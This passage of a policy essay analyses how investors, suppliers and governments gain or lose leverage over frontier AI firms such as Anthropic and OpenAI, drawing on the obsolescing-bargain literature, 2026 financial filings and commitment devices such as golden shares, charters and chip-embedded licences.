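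The counterargument is that someone has to decide how the military may use AI, and Anthropic's founders were not elected. Voters can remove a president, legislatures write the laws he uses, and courts can overrule him. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses of its product. Amodei accepted part of this when he wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

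Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected in June that the order had not come from a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That objection seems right. It is reasonable for a government to have the power to stop a dangerous model, but much less so if one department can use it without showing its evidence to anyone able to overrule the decision.

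William III had to share power with Parliament because it could refuse him money. Similarly, an American president shares power over AI to the extent that Congress, the courts or the states can refuse him. Congress wrote both supply-chain laws for hostile or compromised suppliers, and it did not vote on using them against a company because of the company's terms of service.

Courts have been an uneven check on the government. Lin blocked most of its measures against Anthropic within about a month, which probably saved the firm billions of dollars. The appeals court left the other designation in force throughout its review and then upheld it. No judge ruled on the June order before it ended. A firm with less money or fewer customers might have given up the two limits in February.

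The OpenAI conditions come closest to fully sharing power. OpenAI had to satisfy two officials elected by different voters, who published the agreed terms and left the veto with a committee instead of keeping it for themselves. The talks took more than a year, which suited a corporate restructuring. Such a slow process would be less useful against a model that was already on sale and that officials believed could help someone attack a bank.

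## Whether AI revenue ends the dependence

OpenAI accepted conditions from two attorneys general in 2025 partly because it had to restructure before SoftBank's deadline. A firm that could fund its plans from its own income would face no such deadline. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so a frontier AI firm may soon be able to do this. It would still need chips, electricity and government permission, and extra revenue would not affect its access to all three in the same way.

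### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies, gives the classic account of how a useful outsider loses its leverage. A country may have copper in the ground but no capital, engineers or foreign customers. A mining company has all three and could take them elsewhere, so it can insist on low taxes and a long concession. Nobody knows whether the mine will be profitable, and the company bears that risk.

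Once the mine is working, the risk is over and the company can't move the shaft. Local staff learn to run the mine, and the low taxes begin to look too generous to foreigners. The government raises them, demands a share of the mine and may eventually take it over. Vernon called this an obsolescing bargain. It resembles the hold-up of the printing-press owner, except that a government can also change the law.

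The American companies Anaconda and Kennecott ran Chile's largest copper mines for decades. Chile gradually taxed them more heavily and acquired 51% of the main mines in the late 1960s. In 1971, its Congress voted unanimously to nationalise the mines. Oil-producing countries similarly raised their share from small royalties to about half the profits by the early 1950s, before the takeovers of the 1970s.

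Theodore Moran's history of the Chilean case, *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence* (1974), describes a less steady decline in the companies' leverage. In 1955, for example, Chile cut their taxes to encourage them to invest more. An outsider can regain leverage whenever the other side needs something new from it.

Researchers then tested whether the same thing happened to factories. In *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments*, Nathan Fagre and Louis Wells (1982) examined how much ownership American companies kept in their Latin American subsidiaries. Companies with more advanced technology generally kept more, as did those whose subsidiaries exported to other parts of the same company.

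Stephen Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. He found that bargaining power did affect the terms, but that manufacturers did not lose it as regularly as mining companies did. Where technology kept changing, a company's power declined slowly and could even grow, because a government that seized its factory would lose access to newer technology. The study measured ownership, which is only one of the terms a company and a government bargain over, so it may have missed concessions on taxes or jobs.

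An AI firm resembles the host government when dealing with most outsiders, but the foreign company when dealing with a government.

| Other party | Before the deal | After the deal | How the bargain should age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | Firm is like a country without capital | Firm is like a country with a working mine | Quickly, unless the firm needs more money |
| Data-centre builder | Firm is like a country without a mine | Builder cannot move the building | When the contract ends |
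| Chip designer | Firm is like a country that wants a new technology | Firm still wants the next generation | Slowly |
| Government | Firm is like the foreign company | Firm keeps bringing newer models | Slowly, if the models keep improving |

Microsoft's experience with OpenAI partly fits the pattern. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts in 2025 and its exclusive licence in 2026, after OpenAI had found other backers. But OpenAI's early investors got better terms when OpenAI removed the cap on their profits. It did so because it still needed new money, as Chile did in 1955, and new investors would not accept the cap.

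### The funding gap

A firm's funding gap, roughly the amount it still needs from investors, is its planned spending over some period minus its revenue in that period and the cash it already holds. If there is a gap, the firm must find outside money or cut its plans; otherwise it is self-financing.

Closing the gap improves the firm's outside option. In the earlier example of a project worth 100, the firm could make only 20 by itself, and a lone investor who could earn 30 elsewhere got 55. If revenue lets the firm build something worth 60 by itself, the surplus falls to 10 and the investor gets 35. If the firm can make 70 by itself, there is no surplus left and it has no reason to deal with the investor.

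A firm can usually close the gap between its spending and its revenue by scaling back its plans. Compute commitments make this harder because the firm owes the money even if it no longer wants the computing capacity.

### Anthropic's gap

Anthropic held $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026, according to The Tech Portal. It expected its listing and the sale of shares to seven technology companies to raise another $104.8 billion after fees, Observer reports. Together these make about $237 billion. The banks that ran the listing could also buy up to 147 million more shares, which would add about $12 billion before fees.

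In its 2 November filing, Anthropic reported commitments of $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. The $237 billion would cover the amount due within 12 months about 3.4 times over, but only about 26% of the total. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), an amendment on 10 November raised total commitments to $900.9 billion and the amount due within 12 months to $70.7 billion, but these changes hardly affect either ratio.

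Neither ratio includes revenue, and the payments are spread over 19 years. Business Today reports that a little more than $450 billion falls due by 2030 and about the same amount between then and 2045. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about half of its revenue on costs other than compute. If that continued, the other half could go towards the commitments. The table applies this assumption to the four and a quarter years from October 2026 to the end of 2030.

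| Average revenue a year | Half of it, over 4¼ years | Plus $237 billion | Gap against $450 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $128 billion | $365 billion | $85 billion |
| $81 billion | $172 billion | $409 billion | $41 billion |
| $100 billion | $213 billion | $450 billion | None |
| $150 billion | $319 billion | $556 billion | None, with $106 billion to spare |

Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. If revenue stayed at that level, Anthropic would be about $41 billion short by 2030. With fairly modest growth, it could pay for all the commitments it had signed by November without new investment.

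Anthropic has hardly needed investors to cover its running costs so far. Mowshowitz points out that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, though NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) notes that Anthropic attributed part of the improvement to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers.

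By this measure, investors had already lost much of their leverage over Anthropic before gaining any general vote. They could regain it if Anthropic signs many more contracts, as Mowshowitz expects, or if its revenue falls. Revenue could fall because about 80% of first-half sales depended on how much customers used Claude, and many customers can stop at any time. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, report that five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The customers can leave within weeks, while Anthropic's contract with Amazon lasts until 2036.

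### A loss that used almost no cash

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, even as its cash grew. Its operating losses for the period were only about $1.3 billion. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

Most of the difference came from its convertible notes. Suppose a firm borrows $1 billion on a note that converts into shares worth $1 billion, and the firm's value then triples. The shares would now be worth $3 billion, so accountants record that the firm owes $2 billion more and has made a $2 billion loss. This loss comes from investors valuing the firm more highly, and no money has left the firm.

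Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports the charge for earlier years, and Financial Express (2026) reports it for the first nine months of 2026.

| Period | Revenue | Net loss | Charge on notes and similar instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 2024 | $0.4 billion | $8.3 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $42.0 billion | $34.3 billion |
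| January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $104.0 billion | $94.3 billion |

The charge accounts for about 91% of the 2026 loss. Subtracting the operating losses as well leaves about $8 billion, which must come from other financial items and taxes. The operating result and cash flow are much better guides than the net loss to whether Anthropic needs investors.

### Why reports of the commitments kept rising

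Earlier reports gave lower totals for Anthropic's commitments, mainly because they counted different things.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | At least $518 billion | Spending over ten years, from a confidential draft |
| October | More than $600 billion | Commitments in a later draft, with up to $150 billion more under negotiation |
| 26 October | Up to $807 billion | Journalists' additions of the contracts in the public prospectus |
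| 2 November | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, through 2045 |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |

Anthropic blacked out the total in the October prospectus, so newspapers added up the contracts themselves. IBTimes UK warns that these sums include spending that may never happen. The $518 billion covered a decade, while the November totals cover nearly two decades. Part of the increase could be real, because Anthropic may have signed some of the deals it was still negotiating in October.

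### OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI's gap is much wider. In July it told prospective partners in a computing deal that it expected $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030, with annual revenue rising from $36 billion to $350 billion. It planned to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure over the same period. It also planned to spend $262 billion on everything else, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. That leaves a shortfall of $278 billion before counting cash in hand.

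Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) reports that OpenAI had more than $100 billion of cash at the end of September 2026 and had raised about $15 billion of a new funding round by early December. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion during 2026. If it did so at an even rate, about $244 billion of its forecast cash burn through 2030 remained at the start of October. Subtracting the cash and new funding leaves a gap of roughly $130 billion. The Financial Times reported in September that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March would run out by 2028, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026).

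OpenAI has changed its forecasts often. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) gives three of them, and CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) adds newer figures for two of the years they cover.

| Year | Forecast in early 2025 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $8 billion burned | $17 billion burned | $25 billion burned | $45 billion burned |
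| 2027 | $20 billion burned | $35 billion burned | $57 billion burned | $40 billion burned |
| 2028 | $11 billion burned | $47 billion burned | $85 billion burned | Not reported |
| 2029 | $12 billion gained | $8 billion burned | $51 billion burned | Not reported |
| 2030 | $41 billion gained | $38 billion gained | $39 billion gained | Not reported |

OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026 has more than quintupled in under two years. The forecast from early 2026 totals $179 billion over the five years, compared with $305 billion in a projection from May and $278 billion in one from July, although OpenAI may not have measured cash the same way each time.

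The $278 billion also leaves out some of the dependence. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, explains that OpenAI's planned spending could rise while its burn fell because partners finance much of the construction. OpenAI needs less from shareholders as a result, but more from the companies that build its data centres and the lenders behind them. (Part of the increase from $600 billion may be a change of definition, since only the later figure includes infrastructure.)

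None of OpenAI's figures comes from published, audited accounts. Newspapers obtained them from presentations and unnamed people, and a forecast to 2030 is as much a hope as an estimate. Reports of current revenue also conflict. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* cites annualised figures of both $50 billion and $70 billion. OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss was $10.9 billion on an adjusted basis, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), or about $13.5 billion including pay in shares, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

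Anthropic is legally liable for the filings its figures come from, but companies' quarterly results are usually unaudited too. The two firms have also historically calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Their sales can therefore be compared only roughly, but no likely adjustment would close the gap between a quarterly loss of more than $10 billion and one of $567 million.

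If a wide gap gives investors leverage, it should show in OpenAI's fundraising. In September OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was having trouble raising $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026). It also had no official credit rating, which makes borrowing more expensive. Investors have so far pressed for a lower price, and none has publicly asked for board seats or a veto. OpenAI could probably resist such a demand while it still has $100 billion. It would find the same demand much harder to refuse in early 2028 if it came from one of the few companies able to invest tens of billions.

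### Alphabet and Meta return to outside investors

Revenue does not reliably end a company's need for outside money. Google's parent Alphabet and Facebook's parent Meta paid for AI out of advertising profits for years, but both are now raising large sums.

Yet Alphabet sold about $85 billion of shares in June 2026, the largest share sale until then (Dina, 2026, *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure*). In August it borrowed $25 billion at higher interest rates than before and said it would now sell bonds in the United States twice a year (Dina, 2026, *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*). In November it borrowed another €6 billion.

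Alphabet's operations produced $174 billion of cash in the year to March 2026, according to Verdict's *Alphabet plans $80bn equity raise as Berkshire invests $10bn* (2026). It later planned to invest $195 billion to $205 billion during 2026, mostly because of AI. That left one of the world's most profitable companies about $21 billion to $31 billion short for the year, before counting its savings. It raised far more than that, partly because it expected to spend even more in 2027. It also set aside about $30 billion for taxes on employees' shares.

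Meta is also raising money from investors. It sold $15 billion of bonds on 3 November, after $25 billion in April and $30 billion the year before, and could raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares, according to The Standard's *Meta raises US$15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026). The next day it borrowed €9 billion in its first bond sale in euros. Meta also borrows through separate companies. It planned to own 20% of a data centre in Texas, while a company backed by the investment firm BlackRock would own the rest and borrow $12 billion. Meta would pay rent for 20 years. Investors wanted more than 7% interest, about 0.4 percentage points more than on a similar deal nine months earlier, Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Latest AI Data Center Debt Raise Could Reportedly Cost More* (2026) reports.

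Competition can keep even a profitable firm raising outside money for as long as it wants to grow faster than its profits allow. But Alphabet and Meta have a strong bargaining position. Investors offered about $115 billion for the $25 billion of bonds that Alphabet sold in August. Half of the $10 billion of Alphabet shares that Berkshire Hathaway bought in June carry no votes. If lenders demanded a say in how Google builds its models, Alphabet could refuse their money and invest about $174 billion instead of $200 billion. OpenAI could not close its funding gap with a similar cut of about an eighth.

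Either firm would probably pay a higher interest rate long before it offered a lender any control. Investors accept this, and they are likely to accept it from Anthropic too as its finances come to resemble those of the two firms.

### More revenue needs more chips and power

Anthropic earns almost all its revenue by running models on other companies' chips. Its revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Sales grew so fast over that period that its spending on compute still almost quadrupled, though with flat sales it could have cut that spending by about four-fifths.

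Revenue per dollar of compute then fell in the third quarter, as Anthropic paid for new capacity before that capacity could bring in much revenue. Anthropic had linked the earlier improvement to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so a supplier that withheld machines today would reduce Anthropic's income a year or more later.

Money does weaken individual suppliers' leverage. Google and AMD have tied part of Anthropic's funding to leasing or installing their own equipment. Anthropic has argued that the listing could give it more freedom to choose equipment and sources of finance, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). A firm with $237 billion can turn down a chip that comes with a loan, or pay a new cloud provider to build capacity.

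Revenue can't end an AI firm's dependence on a supplier when no alternative is available. Anthropic warns that efforts to make enough advanced chips outside Taiwan are at an early stage and may not reduce its dependence in the foreseeable future. It also competes for compute with larger companies that design their own chips. Buying TSMC would cost several times the cash Anthropic has, and Taiwan's government would have strong reasons to forbid the sale.

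Electricity is easier to buy. In late September Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend $3.4 billion on gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not confirm the Financial Times' account. Owning generators would reduce a grid company's leverage over one site, but Anthropic would then need turbines, gas and a permit to burn it. In June 2026 American federal regulators ordered all six regional grid operators they oversee to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres, so the terms of grid access are still changing.

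As an AI firm grows, it can become less dependent on investors' money and more dependent on chips. Investors have the most leverage over a young firm with little revenue, while the chipmaker TSMC would have the most leverage over a rich firm whose customers use its models all day. However, TSMC is poorly placed to use that leverage against a single firm.

### Whether governments need the firms

Revenue does not free a firm from needing government permission. A government can withdraw a licence from a profitable firm as easily as from a struggling one, and it may be more willing to do so if the firm will survive. Its power to refuse would weaken only if refusing did too much harm to the government itself.

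Government contracts bring in under 2% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Financial Express. That share does not measure how much the government relies on Claude, since even a cheap subscription can become essential to an agency that builds its daily work around it. The American government's attempt to do without Anthropic's models in 2026 is better evidence of that reliance.

President Trump gave some departments six months to stop using Claude, which suggests that it was more than a convenience but that the government expected to manage without it. The Pentagon found a replacement at once. The government also kept Anthropic's best models off the market for 18 days in June, which it would be unlikely to have done if it could not function without them.

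Some evidence points the other way. Officials still wanted Mythos while defending their claim that Anthropic was a security risk. The model's hacking skills made it harder to replace than an ordinary chatbot. Kobrin's findings would favour the firm in a case like this. Anthropic can keep its bargaining power with officials as long as it has a better model than its competitors and another one coming.

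A government can depend on AI without depending on any one company. If its tax offices, hospitals and armed forces all run on AI but can switch between three suppliers, it can still threaten to replace any of them. The firms would have much more leverage if one of them pulled far ahead, or if they all refused the same demand. For now, OpenAI's willingness to replace Anthropic suggests that the government has more leverage than the firms.

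A government that cannot do without a company's product has less reason to shut the company down but more reason to take control of it, so reliance does not always make a government more respectful. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude, and Chile nationalised its copper industry because it depended on copper.

A government might gain less from seizing an AI firm than governments gained from seizing mines. It could take the firm's computers and models, and the models would keep working, but it would need the researchers to make better ones, and they could quit. OpenAI's staff quickly threatened to leave in 2023. This protection would weaken if AI took over most of the research, because the government could then seize the systems doing that work.

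Governments might also come to rely on the firms for economic stability. Morgan Stanley expected companies worldwide to issue about $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026. If pension funds and banks hold enough of it, officials may fear that the failure of a large AI firm would endanger those institutions. Governments rescued several banks in 2008 because of similar fears, then regulated banks more strictly. An AI firm whose failure officials feared might likewise be safe from closure but still have to accept inspectors.

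Investors do not seem to think that governments have lost the power to refuse AI firms permission. After the Democrats' victories in the American elections of 3 November 2026, some investors feared that closer regulation would slow the AI industry, according to The Straits Times' *Meta sells first bonds in euros, raises €9 billion*. There would be stronger evidence that government permission no longer mattered if a ministry could not replace its AI supplier within a year, or if officials exempted a firm from a law because they could not risk a quarrel with it. Nothing close to either happened in 2026.

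### What it would take to do without chipmakers

Selling more subscriptions will not end a firm's physical dependence on its suppliers. The dependence would end only if AI could do the suppliers' work on equipment the firm controlled, and that work includes much more than designing a chip.

| Supplier to replace | What AI would have to do | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Design competitive processors | Google and Amazon design their own, with human engineers |
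| Chip manufacturers | Build and run an advanced factory | No frontier AI firm owns one |
| Makers of lithography machines | Build the machines, with their lasers and mirrors | Only ASML sells the most advanced kind |
| Power companies | Build, fuel and repair power stations | Firms buy generators from other manufacturers |
| Mines, chemical plants and builders | Extract, purify, transport and assemble materials | People and conventional machines do nearly all of it |

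No one has shown that an AI system can run any of these stages without people. The strongest models work mainly on computers, writing software and helping with research. Exame reports that OpenAI's plans include chips and robots, but a firm that designs a chip still needs a manufacturer, and a useful robot would fall far short of an automated chip industry.

Past projects suggest that building chip factories and bringing new chipmaking machines into use is slow. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024, using a process it had already mastered. ASML delivered early extreme ultraviolet machines to chipmakers around 2010, but they first used the technology in large-scale production almost a decade later. AI might greatly shorten the design work, but it would do less to reduce the time needed for concrete to set or for new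 machines to be tested.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Success might let the firm do the same work with fewer chips. But it would also make each additional chip more valuable, so the firm might well want more of them, as it did when its revenue per dollar of compute rose. Or the firm might decide it had enough chips and stop growing, which would weaken any threat to withhold new ones but still leave it needing spare parts, power and replacements.

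Even if a firm's AI could design a complete chip industry, the firm would need robots to build it, chips to control the robots, lithography machines from ASML and permits for the factories. Its existing suppliers would therefore keep their leverage during construction. If they recognised what they were helping to build, they could ask for more than money before they helped.

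## Whether a concession won now would last

A chipmaker or government that won a veto over an AI firm's models might later lose it. The firm would have agreed because it needed something, and would have less reason to honour the deal once it had what it wanted. OpenAI's cap on investors' profits, for instance, lasted only until new investors objected to it. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to believe because its maker will later gain from breaking it.

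### Why people with passing power want lasting institutions

In *Our Argument*, a chapter on the origins of democracy, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) ask why people strong enough to demand better policies would also demand the vote. They distinguish de facto political power, which is what a group can do by force or weight of numbers, from de jure political power, which is what a country's institutions allow the group to decide.

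People without the vote occasionally have a great deal of de facto power because they can threaten a revolution. The threat seldom lasts, since they have to organise themselves and the army has to be unable to stop them. The ruling elite can offer them money or lower taxes, but they know the elite will have little reason to keep its promises once the danger has passed. If they refuse to settle for promises, the elite can avoid a revolution only by giving them the vote, which lets them make the decisions themselves and still gives them power when they can no longer threaten a revolution.

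Acemoglu and Robinson quote J. R. Stephens, who campaigned for working men's votes in 1839, as saying that universal suffrage meant a good coat, hat, roof and dinner for every working man. A frightened government could have handed out coats and dinners at once, but the vote would let workers keep demanding them. Workers would not have needed the vote if they had expected to stay as strong as they were then.

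By this reasoning, an outsider whose leverage is about to fade has the most to gain from a formal right. A chipmaker that expects to remain indispensable has less need of one, because it can ask for something new with each order.

Most of the moves to democracy that Acemoglu and Robinson consider came amid unrest or threats of revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who proposed Britain's 1832 Reform Act, said he wanted to "prevent the necessity of revolution". These cases fit their theory, but they also fit the simpler idea that frightened rulers make concessions. The Act also divided the reformers by giving the vote to many middle-class men but not to most workers, who then lost their allies. An AI firm could similarly satisfy its largest cloud provider and leave everyone else seeking concessions with less support.

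Acemoglu argues that rulers have particular trouble making believable promises because no outside agency has the power to hold them to their word. Courts can enforce a firm's promises, so outsiders have better reason to believe a firm than a ruler. A firm would lose this advantage if it became powerful enough to ignore the courts.

### When breaking the agreement pays

Suppose an AI firm accepts a veto over its releases in return for chips. The agreement has five years left, and the firm would earn 10 more each year without the veto. If it breaks the agreement, it pays a one-time penalty of 30. Breaking it would therefore leave the firm 20 better off over the five years, so it drops the veto. A penalty above 50 would make it keep the agreement.

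That assumes the firm will certainly have to pay. If it has an even chance of escaping the penalty, the penalty must be above 100 to have the same effect. If the firm is certain to pay but discounts future income at 10% a year, it values the five years of gains at only about 38, so a penalty of 40 would be enough.

Suppose the penalty is 60, which is enough when the two sides sign. If the firm then grows, it will have more to gain from releasing its models freely.

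| Firm's size | Gain over five years from dropping the veto | With a fixed penalty of 60 | With a penalty that grows with the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at signing | 50 | Keeps the veto | 60, so keeps the veto |
| Twice as large | 100 | Drops it | 120, so keeps the veto |
| Four times as large | 200 | Drops it | 240, so keeps the veto |

Wealth alone does not make it worthwhile for a firm to break the agreement. If breaking it still gained the firm 50 and the penalty were 60, the firm would lose 10 however rich it was. Wealth can matter if the firm previously could not afford the penalty. A firm with only 20 in cash might be unable to pay a penalty of 30, even though breaking the agreement would be profitable in the long run. The European Union's fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover avoid part of this problem because they grow with the firm.

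A large penalty for breaking the agreement does not help if the outsider is willing to sell its veto back, because the two sides can then cancel the agreement together and the firm never pays the penalty. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights at OpenAI in a similar exchange. A veto is more likely to last if its holder cares about what the veto protects or has no right to accept money for it.

### What could hold a firm to its word

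Outsiders could put a concession into several kinds of legal or technical arrangement, which differ in how easily the firm can escape them.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | Does enforcement need the original leverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan or supply contract | The lender or supplier, through a court | Both parties together | No while it runs, but renewal does |
| Company charter and share classes | Directors and shareholders, through a court | The board and the shareholders whose consent the charter requires | No, if the outsider can block amendments |
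| Regulator's condition | The regulator, often through a court | The regulator, sometimes only with the firm's agreement | No, but officials must be willing to act |
| Statute | Officials and courts | The legislature | No, though a rich firm may influence legislators |
| Golden share | Its holder, through a court | The company, with the holder's consent | No |
| Licence built into chips | Whoever issues the licence, by refusing to renew it | The issuer | Yes, because the firm must still need those chips |

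Suppliers' contracts with Anthropic already give them rights that their non-voting shares do not, such as conditions on when the firm can draw their financing (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). There is no sign that a supplier has used these rights to pressure the firm.

Conditions on financing stop mattering once the money is paid. When Anthropic listed its shares, Google and AMD paid $12.5 billion that they had promised subject to conditions, so Anthropic no longer has to meet the conditions on that part of the money. If one of those conditions had been an outside safety test, Google and AMD would have given up that requirement by paying early.

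A contract can last much longer if it creates a body that can make its own decisions. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, an American ice-cream maker, in 2000, the sale agreement gave an independent board responsibility for Ben & Jerry's social mission. The board remained after the shareholders had sold the company and lost their leverage.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Seven American states then withdrew pension investments worth almost $1 billion from Unilever, its parent company at the time, according to Fortune (2026). Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told the magazine that Unilever could not easily remove Ben & Jerry's directors however much damage they did, and called the arrangement ill-considered.

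Unilever bypassed the board by selling the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream. In December 2025 the company that had taken over Unilever's ice-cream brands introduced new rules for the board, including term limits, that forced out its chair. By then the agreement had constrained the brand's owner for 25 years, but the owner still controlled the money and most of the business, and gradually weakened the board.

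Charters can protect an outsider better, as long as the firm cannot rewrite them alone. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before Anthropic's listing, converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, but loops presumes that it somehow lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

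The trust kept its majority of board appointments after the listing, but lost some of its power. A board committee that the founders control can now help overrule one of its four appointments. In The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Fried said this and other changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is run. An outsider negotiating a charter right would therefore need to block changes to the surrounding rules as well as to the right itself.

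The conditions that the attorneys general set for OpenAI do not depend on another restructuring, but a later attorney general could decline to enforce them. The Commerce Department's licence requirement for Anthropic's models was far less durable, because it took only one letter to impose and another to remove. Repealing a statute usually takes longer, because a legislature has to pass a new law. But legislators can leave a statute in place and cut the budget of the agency that enforces it.

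### A golden share with no end date

The US government, an outsider to U.S. Steel, used brief leverage to gain a lasting right in the company, known as a golden share. It could have permanently blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of the company, and The Republic's *Trump gets 'golden share' power in US Steel buyout* reports that this possibility forced Nippon to offer more. Unwinding the sale after it had gone through would have been much harder.

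Nippon wanted the government's powers to expire after three or four years, but officials insisted on keeping them indefinitely, according to The Daily Upside. The share that carries these powers pays nothing and the government cannot sell it, according to press reports cited by the law firm Cravath. So the government cannot sell the veto to someone friendlier to the company, though it could still agree not to use it.

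The share has already affected the company's decisions. In September 2025, three months after the sale, U.S. Steel planned to stop sending steel to its plant in Granite City, Illinois, for processing. It dropped the plan after the government reportedly threatened to use the share.

The share is permanent, but some of its protections are temporary. Holland and Alper report that it stops the company from closing or idling plants without the president's consent only "before certain time frames". Trump holds the veto personally for now, so its use depends on what he wants from the company.

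Higher law can also cancel a golden share. In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against the British government's golden share in the airport operator BAA because it restricted the movement of capital between member states. A country that wanted a golden share in an AI firm would need to check whether its treaties allow one.

### Licences built into chips

A licence built into a chip could make the forbidden use technically difficult, whereas the other instruments punish a firm for breaking its word or let someone ask a court to stop it. A secure component in the chip would allow a certain amount of computing, then block further computing until it received a new digitally signed licence. An outsider could refuse to renew the licence if the firm started a training run without permission.

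Safety licences for AI chips are still mostly a proposal, though chipmakers have used a simpler version commercially. Intel has sold server processors with extra features that customers unlock by paying for a licence. A safety licence would face much more determined attempts to break it, because a large AI firm has skilled engineers and physical possession of the chips. It would also have to distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary work, which is harder than switching on a feature.

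Chip licences would become more effective as a firm grows, whereas a fixed penalty would not. Suppose a firm's existing chips work without licences, 15% of the remaining old chips fail each year, and every new chip needs a licence. If the firm doubles its total computing power each year, the old chips will provide 42.5% of it after one year and about 18% after two. If its total computing power stays constant, they will still provide about 72% after two years.

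The outsider would still depend on the firm having no good source of unlicensed chips. Whoever issued the licences could also switch off models for reasons unrelated to safety. Requiring two independent bodies to approve a refusal would reduce that risk, but a dangerous training run might continue while they disagreed.

### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

A firm's promise is especially fragile when the firm can change it alone. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It removed that commitment in February 2026.

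Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer. A developer that stopped would also no longer be able to do safety research on the strongest models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust, because among the commitments Anthropic abandoned was a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Some other critics said that a promise to delay if necessary should not lapse just because competitors carry on. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The warning weakens the charge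 that Anthropic misled people, but it also means that the pledge was least secure when it would have been hardest to keep.

Anthropic made this promise unilaterally. No outsider had given it money or chips in return, and none had a right to enforce the promise. Anthropic lost some trust by breaking it but faced no fixed penalty. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how a firm would treat a veto it had granted in exchange for money or chips, but it is a good reason not to let the firm amend such a veto alone.

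Anthropic's reasoning also suggests that a rule covering every firm would be easier to keep. Suppose half of the 10 a year in the earlier example comes from customers who would otherwise go to competitors. If the same veto applied to those competitors, the firm would gain only 5 a year by dropping it, or 25 over five years, so the penalty of 30 would be enough to deter it. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow development alone without regulation.

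### Whether a concession finds defenders

A concession may last longer than these calculations imply, because people come to depend on it. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why democracy can survive after the threat of revolution has gone. Political parties and trade unions form to take advantage of elections, and they would lose what they had built if elections were abolished. Trustees, auditors and safety staff might defend an outside check on an AI firm for similar reasons.

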